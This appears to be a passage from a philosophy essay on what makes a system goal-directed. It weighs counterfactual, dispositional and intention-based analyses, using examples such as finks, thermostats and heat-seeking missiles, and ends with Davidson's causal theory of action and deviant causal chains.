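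Nissen had used examples like these against Nagel in 1981. In one, a person has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, a person has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would quickly pull a muscle. A defender might reply that persistence only requires a system to cope with some disturbances, and that the first person could probably cope with a stiff key. But we can also imagine someone who is on his way to unlock a door and would give up at any difficulty.

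The salmon is what philosophers call a "fink". C. B. Martin introduced the term in 1994 in a debate about dispositions, which are properties such as fragility and solubility that are tied to what a thing would do. He imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that cuts off the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live before contact, even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. A live wire therefore can't be defined as one from which current would flow into a conductor that touched it.

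David Lewis tried to repair such definitions in 1997. He noticed that finks generally work by changing the thing itself, so he added the condition that the thing must keep the relevant intrinsic property long enough to produce the effect. For the cat, the test becomes whether it would catch a mouse if one came out and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough. The salmon then makes no difference, because it would change the cat. But a reductionist has to be careful about which properties she includes, because if she requires the cat to go on wanting a mouse, she is using a desire to identify the goal.

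### Wounded prey and the bowl of cream

Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that systematically misses, so that it generally wounds its prey without killing it. The bird is trying to kill, but the counterfactual proposal implies that its goal is to wound, because wounding is what it does and would do in other circumstances. Bedau raises a similar objection about malfunctioning systems in general, which may be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state.

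Tugby fills in Ehring's example in two ways. The prey may cast unusual shadows that disorient the bird. The shadows would then mask its goal, much as boron rods in a nuclear reactor absorb radiation and prevent a chain reaction that the uranium is still disposed to produce. Alternatively, the bird may only mimic a bird whose goal is to wound. In Lewis's example of mimicry, striking a styrofoam dish makes a noise that annoys a person nearby so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if someone struck it, even though it is not fragile.

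Ehring's example is convincing only if we already accept that the bird aims to kill. We would have good reasons to accept this about a real bird, for example that it eats what it kills. The reasons are less clear for a machine. Imagine a missile that always passes ten metres to the left of the aircraft it follows. A system-property theorist could insist that its goal is to reach a point ten metres to the left of the aircraft, just as she could insist that the thermostat with the slipped numerals has the goal of 18°C. Most people would say that the missile is faulty and is aiming at the aircraft, but they may be relying on what they know about the people who build missiles.

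The bowl of cream is a more serious problem because it does not depend on any malfunction. Scheffler pointed out that if someone put a bowl of cream within the cat's range, the cat would go for that too. If the counterfactual about the mouse makes catching a mouse the goal, the counterfactual about cream also makes getting cream a goal, although the proposal was supposed to tell the two apart. Lewis's condition does not help, since the cat would keep its liking for cream throughout.

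In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) replies to one version of the difficulty. He defends the view that a system's goal is whatever state it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach. He considers a rat that can find its way to food from anywhere in a maze, and that always touches the food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards. Kodaj argues that neither has to be a separate goal. Touching the food can count as part of the goal of feeding, and defecating is a by-product because an experimenter could prevent it while still letting the rat feed. The rat's heart also beats whenever it feeds, but we can disregard this as a background condition because it beats in every situation the rat survives.

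These replies work well for things that accompany success, but the cat at the mousehole has not succeeded. Separating the outcomes does not help either, because the cat will chase a mouse or drink cream, whichever it is offered alone. Offering both would show which it prefers, but not which it was waiting for. The cat has both dispositions even when it is asleep, just as a glass is fragile while it stands on a shelf. Kodaj therefore still needs a way to tell which disposition the cat is exercising when it crouches.

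Crouching quietly at a hole improves a cat's chances of catching a mouse but not its chances of getting cream. Someone who wants to explain goals without intentions might therefore add that an outcome is the goal of a behaviour only if the behaviour makes that outcome more likely. This condition correctly rules out the cream, but it also rules out goals that people pursue by means that do not work. A person who dances to bring rain does not make rain more likely, yet rain is her goal. The condition also fails to narrow the cat's goals down to one, because crouching at the hole makes it easier to catch a beetle that comes out.

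### Obstacles and ideal conditions

Woodfield, who was not a system-property theorist himself, suggested how Braithwaite might exclude interference. The goal would be the outcome the behaviour would have reached without obstacles. He also counted the absence of something essential as an obstacle. This seems to handle the cases of the salmon, the cold weather and the shadows.

But the theorist now has to say what an obstacle is. She can't list every obstacle, because there are indefinitely many. If she instead defines an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the proposal only requires that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome. For example, a stone in a ditch would reach the Moon if nothing prevented it and nothing essential, such as a rocket, were missing.

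Some other wordings are circular. For example, we could say that the dog would leave the cave if the door opened and its goal did not change, but this condition already uses the word "goal". Tugby thinks that a condition about "ideal" circumstances is also circular, though less obviously. Freezing weather is not ideal for a dog that wants to go out, but it may not matter to one that wants to sleep in the cave, so we need to know the dog's goal to decide which circumstances are ideal.

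In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested that a thing has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This proposal needs neither a list nor the word "ideal". Extended to goals, it handles the salmon case, because most cats at mouseholes do not have an owner waiting with a fish. It does less well with Ehring's bird, which wounds its prey in most cases, or with a person who buys a lottery ticket in order to win. It also doesn't solve the problem of the cream, since the cat would go for the cream in a large proportion of cases. Barbara Vetter has raised a worry about triviality even for the original proposal about dispositions.

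### How much does the comparison with dispositions prove?

Tugby argues that the debates about goal-directedness and dispositions ran into the same difficulties in much the same way, although philosophers had overlooked this. Critics of the system-property theory had described fink-like cases at least a decade before Martin did. As the definitions of dispositions ran into trouble, many philosophers came to treat dispositions, or powers, as real and irreducible features of things. Tugby suggests we might think of goal-directedness the same way.

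In *Teleology* he writes that he "cannot rule out" a successful reductive analysis. Repeated failure is a reason for pessimism, but philosophers are still working on counterfactual accounts of dispositions, and one of these accounts might succeed.

Even if no analysis of goals succeeds, goals could still depend entirely on physical mechanisms. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded, whether or not anyone can define fragility. Tugby himself distinguishes grounding from reduction and allows that a system's goal-directed powers might be grounded in lower-level powers. The failure of the counterfactual analysis also doesn't show that intentions determine goals, because some other fact about the system might determine them.

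Most of the counterexamples also involve animals and people. The salmon changes what the cat wants, and the person at the door loses his nerve. We are confident about the cat's and the person's goals partly because we are sure that they have minds. A missile that switched off its own guidance whenever an aircraft came within range would closely resemble Martin's live wire, but it is not at all obvious that its goal would be to hit aircraft.

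### What makes the counterfactuals true?

Even a formula that fitted every case would not tell us what makes it true that the dog would go out if the door opened. The philosopher David Armstrong warned against letting such truths "hang on air". If this one is true because the dog wants to get out, the goal explains the counterfactual and so cannot simply consist in it. Tugby compares this to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A reductionist has to hold that the counterfactuals determine the goal, and explain what makes them true without mentioning goals.

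If flares did draw the Sidewinder away, it would have followed the Su-22 without them. The way engineers connected its heat sensor to its steering explains this without reference to a goal. But the same connections would also make the missile follow a hot enough flare, so they don't explain why the aircraft is its target and the flare is a distraction. The obvious explanation is that the engineers built the missile, and Tremel fired it, to bring down an aircraft.

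## Whose intentions could give a system its goal?

Anyone who explains goals by intentions has to say whose intentions matter. A cat waiting at a mousehole presumably has its own. On this view, a missile's goal must come either from something inside it that resembles an intention or from the intentions of the people who built and fired it. The philosophers who first defended a mental account of goals were thinking mostly about people, but they also had to account for machines.

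### The exchange of 1950

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) criticised the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues, arguing in part that nobody could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The 1943 paper defined a goal in terms of "correlation", but Taylor pointed out that it never defined that word. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. A torpedo that hits a ship ends up in such a relationship with the ship, but a torpedo that runs out of fuel and sinks ends up in one with the seabed. We call the ship the goal, and not the seabed, because we know that navies use torpedoes to hit ships.

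Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal. They complained that Taylor had not said what he thought purpose was, and they asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They then asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices). They thought it would make no important difference, because they wanted to study people and machines by the same methods.

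The man should jump out of the way in either case. But the example begins with the statement that the car has a clear purpose. Without that statement, the driver might be trying to frighten the man, or to catch up with him and return a wallet he dropped. Even if the car would have moved the same way so far in each case, there is a fact about which of these the driver wants. Taylor doubted that there was any such fact about the mechanical car, apart from what somebody built it to do. Rosenblueth and Wiener could say that the car's circuits determine whether it would brake at the last moment, but that explains goals by counterfactuals, which raises all the difficulties about finks and bowls of cream.

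In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he ought to have said what purpose was. On his account, a thing's behaviour is purposeful if the thing desires some future object or state of affairs and behaves in a way it believes will bring this about. It need not feel the desire or be conscious of the belief. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also remarked that an agent does not have to watch his own behaviour to find out what his purpose is. This would be strange if his purpose were just a pattern in that behaviour.

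### The prospector and the float valve

Taylor took the idea from C. J. Ducasse, who had published it in 1926, before cybernetics existed. Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, held that an act X is purposive if it meets three conditions:

- The performer believes in a law that connects X with some result Y, for example that if X occurs, Y occurs.
- The performer desires that Y occur.
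- The desire and the belief jointly cause the performer to do X.

A prospector who digs for gold meets all three of Ducasse's conditions, but a squirrel that stores nuts does not. Ducasse assumed nobody would say the squirrel has a belief about starving next winter or a present desire to avoid it. Storing nuts is useful to the squirrel, but it is not purposive by his definition.

Ducasse also considered a water tank with a ball float. When someone draws off water, the ball falls and opens the intake pipe, so the disturbance itself causes the water to return to its original level. This is negative feedback, but Ducasse called the process "none the less purely mechanical". He thought we call the restored level an "end result", and not simply an effect, because of our own interest in it. Taylor made much the same complaint about torpedoes 24 years later.

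Ducasse warned against inferring a purpose from something's survival. He described a pious man who saw that all the soldiers in a hospital ward had wounds in non-vital organs and took this as evidence of God's mercy, when the soldiers with wounds in vital organs had died. Similarly, a healthy animal must have kept the right proportion of salts in its blood, since otherwise it would have sickened or died, but it does not follow that anything was aiming at that proportion.

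The float valve fails Ducasse's test because it has no beliefs or desires, not because it is a mechanism. He did not mind whether psychologists described belief and desire in terms of consciousness or "neurons and nerve currents", as long as both were present. He therefore saw mechanism and teleology as compatible, and a prospector's digging could be an example of both. Ducasse denied that "inanimate nature" has purposes, but his definition leaves unclear whether an artificial mechanism that did the same job as the prospector's neurons could have them.

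A cyberneticist might accept Ducasse and Taylor's objection to the word "purpose" and say only that torpedoes and tanks have "goals". Tugby allows for this distinction when he says that scientists who give functional explanations are not implying that all goal-directed systems are purposeful agents. But this doesn't answer Taylor's complaint about how anyone identifies a torpedo's goal, whatever we call it.

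### Woodfield's analysis

Andrew Woodfield gave the desire-and-belief theory its most detailed form in his 1976 book *Teleology*. The philosopher Ruth Millikan notes that he wanted to find necessary and sufficient conditions for sentences containing "in order to" and equivalent phrases. In their review of the book, Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) explain his analysis with the example of Pedro, who takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. In the simple version of the analysis, Pedro takes the antibiotic because he wants to cure his flu and believes that taking an antibiotic will contribute to curing it.

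Antibiotics do not work against flu, which is caused by a virus, so Pedro's belief is false. Woodfield's analysis can still explain his behavior, because it requires Pedro to have the belief but does not require it to be true. The analysis also easily accommodates the person who dances to bring rain.

Woodfield added further clauses to deal with counterexamples. In the full version, Pedro's desire and belief start and sustain a second desire, to take an antibiotic. This second desire and a belief that the time is right together produce an inner state that controls the act of taking it. Suppose Pedro's longing to be well makes his hands shake so badly that the pill he is inspecting falls into his mouth and he swallows it. His desire and belief caused him to swallow it, but he did not swallow it in order to get well, so something like these clauses is necessary.

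Before settling on this theory, Woodfield tried to explain purpose without inner states. He considered the view that an action is an organism's purpose if plastic behaviour converges on it and it is the kind of action that benefits the organism, such as eating or drinking. He rejected this view because it fails for an imaginary calf with a genetic anomaly that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. The calf is trying to suck the tail, even though doing so doesn't benefit it.

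He also thought that negative feedback explains how a system controls its behaviour to achieve a purpose, but not what it is for the system to have one. Moreover, some purposive behaviour isn't continuously under feedback control. A fish thrashing in a net is trying to escape, although information from its senses doesn't control every movement.

Taken strictly, the analysis implies that plants, primitive animals and all inorganic systems have no purposes, since they have no desires or beliefs. Woodfield avoided this result by allowing that inner states analogous to desires and beliefs can also produce purposive behaviour, but it is hard to say how close the analogy must be. In a toilet cistern, which works like Ducasse's tank, the height of the float varies with the water level, and a plumber can change the level at which the valve closes by moving the float along its link. Someone could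 call the float's height an analogue of a belief about the current level, and its position on the link an analogue of a desire for a certain level. If that is close enough, nearly every device with negative feedback will qualify, and Woodfield's theory will differ little in practice from the cybernetic one. Otherwise, he needs to say what a cistern lacks that a plant might have.

### Must every goal be desired?

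At the end of his book, Woodfield tried to unite all teleological explanations under the idea that things happen because they are good or because someone believes they are good. To make this fit his analysis of purposes, he proposed that wanting something amounts to believing it is good. He had to give "good" a special sense, because a smoker can want a cigarette without believing it is good for him.

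In *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, Nissen (1984) argued that this unity is an illusion, since being good differs from appearing good. He also pointed out that Woodfield uses "good" to mean "desired" when he explains what people and artefacts are for, but "beneficial" when he explains what organs are for. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues make a similar point about a person who wants to die. Death is good in the sense that the person desires it, but it could not be good in the sense Woodfield applies to organs.

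Nissen also objects, more generally, that not all goals are desired. If he is right, this is a problem for Ducasse and Taylor too. Suppose a conscript is marching towards a front that he dreads. His goal is to reach it by nightfall, but it sounds wrong to say that he wants to get there. A defender could reply that the conscript must want to in some sense, perhaps because he would rather march than face a court martial. But if people "want" to do whatever they do on purpose, "wanting" may just be another name for having a goal, and then it could not explain what having a goal is.

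Despite this, Nissen too explained goals by intentionality in his 1997 book *Teleological Language in the Life Sciences*, where he criticised rival theories that try to avoid it. If having a goal requires real mental states, what biologists say about the goals of plants is at best a useful metaphor. The same is true of what engineers say about the goals of missiles, unless those goals come from the engineers.

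### Bedau's reply to mentalism

Bedau argued against theories of this family in a 1990 paper, *Against Mentalism in Teleology*. Mentalism is the view that teleology depends on minds. The mind in question could belong to the system itself, its maker or an observer.

In his paper on goal-directed systems, Bedau gives three objections to the proposal that a system is goal-directed only relative to a human interest in it. First, the proposal implies that there would have been no goal-directed systems without humans. Second, people take no interest in most of the goals that exist, and there are surely species that nobody will ever discover. Third, taking an interest is not enough, because a marble in a bowl does not acquire a goal when somebody cares whether it returns to the bottom.

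These objections are strong when the proposal is applied to woodpeckers, but weaker when it is applied only to machines. Sidewinders would not exist without humans, so it is hardly surprising if their goals depend on humans too. The third objection still applies to machines, since it shows that an onlooker's interest in what a device does is not enough to give the device a goal.

Bedau's discussion of plants bears on the mentalist view that a system's goals depend on its own mental states. Water makes a plant better off, even though the plant presumably has no psychological attitudes and so cannot take an interest in the water. A vortex in a draining bath also needs water to persist, but water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no welfare. If this kind of benefit distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, a root's growth towards water can be goal-directed even if the plant doesn't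 want anything.

Woodfield's calf is awkward for Bedau, however, because it has a goal that brings it no benefit. Bedau could say that sucking is generally good for calves and that this one is sucking the wrong thing. That may explain why calves suck, but it does not explain why this calf's goal is the tail, which it would keep going back to even if the cow offered a teat. A mentalist can say that the calf wants the tail, but can't say that the root wants anything, and so has to deny that the root literally has a goal.

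Neither example helps much with missiles, which have no welfare and, as far as anyone knows, no wants. A mentalist who says the Sidewinder has a goal will have to explain that goal by people's intentions.

### What do makers contribute?

Everyone agrees that engineers' intentions help to explain why a missile steers as it does. As Tugby says, designers' intentions typically play a large part in the history of a cybernetic system, just as natural selection does in the history of an organism. An intentional theorist makes the stronger claim that what the engineers intended is at least part of what it is for the missile to have its goal.

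A baker's intention to make a round loaf explains why the loaf is round. But being round depends only on the loaf's shape, so a loaf that came out round by mistake would be just as round. By contrast, spilt ink that happened to form a perfect copy of a banknote would not be money, because being money depends on what people and institutions have done and decided. A missile's goal could be like the loaf's roundness or like the banknote's status as money. One way to find out is to imagine cases in which the missile's mechanism and people's intentions don't match.

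In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Tugby takes this to show that a designer's intentions are not enough to give a system a particular goal.

Whether it shows this depends on how the weapon came to follow warm bodies. Suppose an engineer wants to kill enemy soldiers and builds a weapon that follows body heat, without considering that civilians are warm too. An intentional theorist can say that the engineer intended the weapon to follow warm bodies as a means to killing soldiers. On this view, the weapon's goal is to reach warm bodies, which matches both what it does and one of the engineer's intentions.

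But suppose the engineer adds a sensor that detects people without uniforms, so that the weapon will avoid them, and a technician wires it backwards. The weapon now searches for civilians, follows them and finds them again when they hide, though nobody intended this. If the goal comes from the engineer, we have to say that the weapon is trying to avoid civilians and repeatedly failing. A civilian hiding from it would say that it was trying to find her, and she would be right to plan her escape on that basis.

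The case of the missile that always passes ten metres to the left of its target seemed to support the opposite conclusion, since most people would say the missile was aiming at the aircraft. Perhaps they would say this because its flight still looks like a poor attempt to hit the aircraft, whereas the weapon's behaviour does not look like a poor attempt to leave civilians alone. A theorist could also say that a designer's intention determines what a device is for, while the device's organisation determines what it is pursuing. The weapon would then have the function of attacking soldiers and the goal of attacking civilians.

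Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, draws a similar distinction for an artificial organism. He imagines Alice, an expert in building simple living cells out of molecules, who hits her head and confuses the part of a cell that extracts energy with the part that stores information. She can still build a working cell. In Nguyen's view, extracting energy is the biological function of the part that does it, because the cell would die without it. But it is not that part's artefactual function, because Alice intended the part to store information. The miswired weapon is not alive, so it has no biological function. If it has the goal of attacking civilians, its organisation is the obvious explanation.

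Suppose a storm blows through a scrapyard and leaves a heater, a switch and a metal strip connected exactly as they are in a working thermostat. On the system-property theory, a device's history doesn't affect whether it has a goal, so this device is goal-directed. If goals consist in designers' intentions, the device has no goal, even though it would keep a shed at 20°C as reliably as a thermostat from a shop.

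In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter argued that a trait has its function because of what it is now disposed to contribute to an organism's survival, so hearts would have the function of pumping blood even if the whole world had sprung into existence by chance a few minutes ago. An intentional theorist could accept this about hearts and still deny that the scrapyard thermostat has a goal, because a thermostat has no survival to contribute to. Bedau's theory gives another answer, because somebody could benefit from the thermostat without intending anything. For example, it might happen to warm a lost hiker who sheltered in the shed and never noticed it.

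Our judgement about the scrapyard may be unreliable, because the device looks just like something people make for a purpose. The natural nuclear reactor at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, was an accidental regulator that does not look like an artefact. Nearly two billion years ago, groundwater in a deposit of uranium ore slowed neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. As the rock grew hot, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped until the rock cooled and water seeped back in. This looks like negative feedback, and it went on for hundreds of thousands of years, but few people would say that the ore had the goal of not overheating. An intentional theorist can explain why not. A system-property theorist must either accept that it had a goal or find something missing in its organisation, such as a separate sensor.

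People can also give an existing device a new function. Bedau imagines people placing a marble and bowl on various surfaces and watching the marble to see how stable each surface is. The marble rolls exactly as before, but the marble and bowl now have a function they lacked when they were just lying about. They gained this function without any change in their organisation, so organisation cannot fully explain functions.

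It is less clear that the marble and bowl have acquired a goal of their own. Bedau says they have become part of a goal-directed system that includes the people using them, and it is these people who want to know how stable the surface is. Someone who cracks a nut with a stone has the goal of opening the nut, and we do not need to attribute a goal to the stone as well.

In the third century BC Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, devised a float valve that kept the supply vessel of his water clock at a constant level, so that water would flow into the clock at a steady rate. *The Engineering of Purpose* compares his device to a modern flush toilet, in which a float ensures that there is enough water for the next flush. Both devices keep water at a certain level, but their users have unrelated purposes. This may suggest that the mechanism determines the immediate goal and the user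 determines what this goal is good for.

An intentional theorist will reply that Ktesibios and the owner of the toilet both wanted a constant level, so their intentions explain the shared goal equally well. A better test would be a user who does not care about the state the device maintains. Suppose someone installs a thermostat and heater in an attic only because the clicking of the switch scares away mice. The thermostat has the goal of keeping the attic at 20°C if goals come from designers, but not if they come from users, although the attic stays at 20°C either way. So "the intentions of designers and users" combines two proposals, and its defenders need to say whose intentions determine the goal when they differ.

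**Two users with opposed aims.** Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat. She likes it at 18°C and he likes it at 24°C. Whenever one of them turns the dial, the thermostat's goal seems to change. But if the dial is at 18 and Ben only wishes it were at 24, the goal stays the same. So even if users' intentions matter, they have to affect the device somehow, and in this example they do so by changing its organisation.

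The case is harder if Ana and Ben agree on the setting. Ana keeps the flat at 20°C because she thinks this will save her orchids. Ben hates the orchids and agrees to the setting because he thinks it will kill them. If each user's aim gives the thermostat a goal, it has the goals of both saving the orchids and killing them. It would be arbitrary to count only one person's aim. The theorist could say that the thermostat has one goal for Ana and another for Ben, as the same sound can mean different things in two languages. Or the theorist could count only the intention they share, which is to keep the flat at 20°C. This second answer is sensible, but the system-property theorist would give the same answer without asking Ana or Ben.

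The thermostat with the slipped numerals supports the intentional theory better. Its user's intention did affect the device, through the dial, but the room still settled at the wrong temperature. If Bird is right that this thermostat is failing and an identical one with correctly printed numerals is not, the difference must come from what people mean by the numerals. People's intentions therefore seem able to set a standard that a working mechanism fails to meet. This does not show that intentions could give a goal to a device with no suitable mechanism, and the miswired weapon suggests that they cannot always override the mechanism a device has.

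### Three verdicts on a thermostat

A philosopher who explains goals in terms of minds could say that a thermostat that is set to 20°C and works perfectly has no goal, that it gets its goal from people, or that it has a goal by analogy.

Ducasse's and Taylor's definitions imply that a thermostat has no purpose, since it wants nothing and believes nothing. Woodfield was willing to accept this about thermostats and other simple devices, even though he allowed for analogous inner states. He explained why it still sounds natural to say that a thermostat has the purpose of keeping the temperature constant. Somebody built it to do that, so it does have this function, and people project the builder's purpose onto the device. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues describe this projection as psychologically understandable but improper. The main drawback of denying that thermostats have purposes is that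 many useful statements about machines are then false, or true only as statements about functions.

The second verdict is that the thermostat really has a goal, but only because people have given it one. Nguyen makes a similar claim about functions when he writes that a watch has the function of telling time only because its creators intended it to. Words may get their meanings from speakers in a similar way. On this view, an engineer's statements about a thermostat can be literally true even if the thermostat has no mind. The view fits the slipped numerals well, but it is much less convincing for the miswired weapon. It also implies that the scrapyard thermostat has no goal until somebody finds a use for it.

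The third verdict draws on Woodfield's suggestion about analogous inner states. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett discusses how far to take such analogies, in response to Daniel Dennett's practice of treating simple devices as if they had beliefs and aims. Bennett sees no basis for treating a vending machine this way, because it isn't true that the machine does whatever it "thinks" will bring it a nickel. He thinks we can learn something from treating a thermostat this way, but that there is also something wrong with doing so.

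Bennett objects to explaining a thermostat's behaviour by a goal because a single mechanical explanation already covers all of it. The strip bends as the air cools, the switch closes and the heater comes on. Saying that the thermostat wants the room to be warmer doesn't unify behaviours that would otherwise need separate explanations. A cat, by contrast, may stalk a mouse, wait for it, chase it or dig for it, and these activities have different mechanisms but the same goal. A closer analogy to the cat would be a missile that followed heat, switched to radar when it met a flare, and flew to the target's predicted position when it lost both signals.

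## Is it circular to explain goals by intentions?

An intention would explain why a missile that follows a flare is still aiming at an aircraft, and why a cat at an empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse. But a reductionist cannot give this explanation if having an intention is just one way of having a goal. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A reductive analysis of what it is to have a goal may not use any goal-involving term.
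2. "Intention" is a goal-involving term.
3. So a reductive analysis of what it is to have a goal may not use "intention".

The first premise follows from what a reductive analysis is, so the argument depends on the second. The meaning of the words "intention" and "goal" isn't enough to establish it. If a woman intends to catch a bus, then catching the bus is one of her goals, and this seems true by definition. But any correct analysis of goals will state conditions that guarantee a goal, so the guarantee would hold even if goals depended on intentions rather than the reverse.

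To establish the second premise, an objector has to show that nobody can explain what an intention is without mentioning goals. If somebody can, a reductionist may use "intention" as shorthand for that explanation. Similarly, defining an aunt as a parent's sister is not circular, because we can define "sister" without mentioning aunts.

### The hat on the roof

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) imagined a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. When we explain the climb by his wanting the hat back, we assume that a man who wants his hat and believes he must climb a ladder to get it will climb, unless a countervailing factor, such as a fear of ladders, stops him. Malcolm argued that experience could never refute this principle. If the man had a ladder, was not afraid of it, faced no other hindrance, real or imagined, and still did not climb,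 we would conclude that he did not really want or intend to get his hat.

Malcolm contrasted this with a law of neurophysiology, for example that a person's right hand rises whenever her brain is in a certain state. Experience could show that this law is false, even if we set aside cases where the arm is broken or tied down.

Malcolm was following Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised cybernetics), who wrote in 1964 that intending X leads to doing X if nothing interferes, and that this is "part of what we mean by 'intending X'". Malcolm added that the same holds of "want", "purpose" and "goal". If all four words have the same link to behaviour as part of their meaning, defining one by another may not help a reductionist much.

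Defining intention by behaviour does not help much. Malcolm pointed out that nobody can list every factor that might stop someone from acting on an intention, and that some of these factors are other desires and beliefs. For example, a man who is about to climb may stop because he realises he will look ridiculous. System-property theorists had the same trouble listing the obstacles that might stop a dog from leaving a cave.

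Charles Taylor drew the stronger conclusion that no more basic law could explain why intentions lead to actions. In Malcolm's example of a more basic law, going without food always makes people hungry, and physiologists then discover that it does so only by starving the body's cells. The law about cells is more basic because we can use it to predict when the law about food would fail. But we could not discover when an unobstructed intention would fail to lead to action, since we would not call it an intention if it did.

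This argument proves less than it seems to. It is also true by definition that something soluble in water dissolves when someone puts it in water, unless something interferes. Chemists can still explain what makes salt soluble by describing its crystals. Similarly, physiologists might discover which state of the man's brain is his intention to get his hat, even if they could not discover that intentions lead to actions.

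### Explaining an action by its purpose

Elizabeth Anscombe gave a different reason for thinking that intention involves goals. In her 1957 book *Intention*, she argued that an action is intentional if we can ask the agent "Why?" in the sense of asking for a reason. She denied that a mental state makes an action intentional by causing it. She also wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and "trying" is a goal-word.

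George Wilson, in a 1989 book, and Scott Sehon have since argued that explanations of action are teleological and do not reduce to causal explanations. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), Sehon gives the example of a girl, Josephine, who goes upstairs to get her shoes. He thinks that when we explain her action this way, we state what she directed her behaviour at, not what caused it. In his view, when we mention a desire, we identify the state of affairs she was aiming at and perhaps say why it would be of value to her. If Sehon is right, "she went upstairs with the intention of getting her shoes" only restates her goal.

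Sehon also describes how we decide which explanation of this kind to accept. We look for a theory on which the agent is as rational as possible, meaning that she has goals of some value and acts in ways suited to them. Without this requirement, we could say that Josephine went upstairs to get to France. We also consider what she would have done in slightly different circumstances. If she had believed that her shoes were in the kitchen, she would have gone there instead. Blushing fails this test because, even if turning red happened to serve some purpose of Sehon's, he would have blushed whether or not it did.

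These are ways of finding out what someone's goal is, but a critic can still ask what makes it true that she has that goal. Sehon tries to answer this objection, among others, in his 2016 book *Free Will and Action Explanation*, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If truths about people's goals are basic, the second premise is correct and intentions don't help a reductionist.

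Most philosophers disagree with Wilson and Sehon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, the dominant position is still that we explain an action causally when we give the agent's reasons for it. That position offers the best hope of explaining intention without mentioning goals.

### Davidson's causal theory

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Donald Davidson (1963) argued that a person's reason for an action consists of a belief and a "pro attitude", such as a desire, and that this reason causes the action. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson held that the man performs only one action, which we can describe in several ways. His desire and belief give him a reason to flip the switch but not to alert the prowler, so he does not alert the prowler intentionally.

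Davidson's main argument was about what it means to act because of a reason. A man may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise only to please his doctor. He then has a reason for exercising that is not the reason why he does it. Davidson thought that the reason he acts on is the one that causes the action, and he challenged his opponents to explain the difference another way. Sehon can say that the man directs his exercise at pleasing his doctor and not at losing weight, but a causal theorist will ask what this directing consists in.

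On the causal theory, then, to act for an end is to act because one desires it and believes that the action will help bring it about. Ducasse and Richard Taylor had said much the same about purpose. No word in the second half of this definition obviously refers to a goal. If the definition is correct, a reductionist can replace "intention" with "desire", "belief" and "cause", and the second premise is false unless one of these itself involves goals.

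### The climber who lets go

In his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", Davidson described a case that his own theory gets wrong. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip.

The climber has a desire and believes that loosening his hold would satisfy it. This desire and belief would give him a reason to let go, and they also cause him to let go. So he satisfies every condition in the definition, but he does not let go intentionally. His fingers slip because he is nervous, and their slipping isn't directed at anything.

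Philosophers call the sequence of events in a case like the climber's a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", but wrote that he despaired of spelling out what this way is. If we can only describe it as the way desires and beliefs cause the things people do on purpose, then the theory explains purpose in terms of purpose.

A causal chain can also deviate outside the body. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man does not kill the victim intentionally, or at least it seems odd to say that he does. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks that cases like this are harder for a causal theorist to handle than the climber's.

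That may be true for someone defining intentional killing, but the pigs are no problem for a theory of goals. The man did shoot in order to kill, as the causal theory implies, although the victim didn't die in the way he planned. The climber is a problem because the theory implies that his letting go had a goal when it had none.

### Attempts to state the right way

We might require that the climber's desire and belief first produce a further desire to loosen his hold right then. *On deviant causal chains*, which argues that we need no general criterion of deviance, considers a remedy like this, and Woodfield's extra clauses had a similar purpose. But Davidson had already pointed out that we could then ask how the further desire caused the climber to let go. He might decide to drop his partner and be so horrified at himself that he loses his grip before he carries out the decision.

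Myles Brand proposed in 1984 that nothing may come between the mental event and the start of the bodily process. This excludes cases in which nervousness comes between the two. Keil objects that it also excludes many ordinary actions, in which there is a gap between them.

Alvin Goldman suggested in 1970 that desires and beliefs cause intentional actions in a characteristic way, and that philosophers could leave it to neuroscience to describe how. David Armstrong compared the deviant cases to a computer that produces a certain output because of some internal disorganisation rather than through its standard operation.

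Keil replies that the distinction between normal and deviant causal chains does not exist in nature. He compares it to the distinction between a medicine's main effects and its side effects, which depends on what we want from the medicine. Before physiologists could look for what is special about deviant brain processes, someone would have to sort movements into intentional and unintentional ones, which requires the concept of intention.

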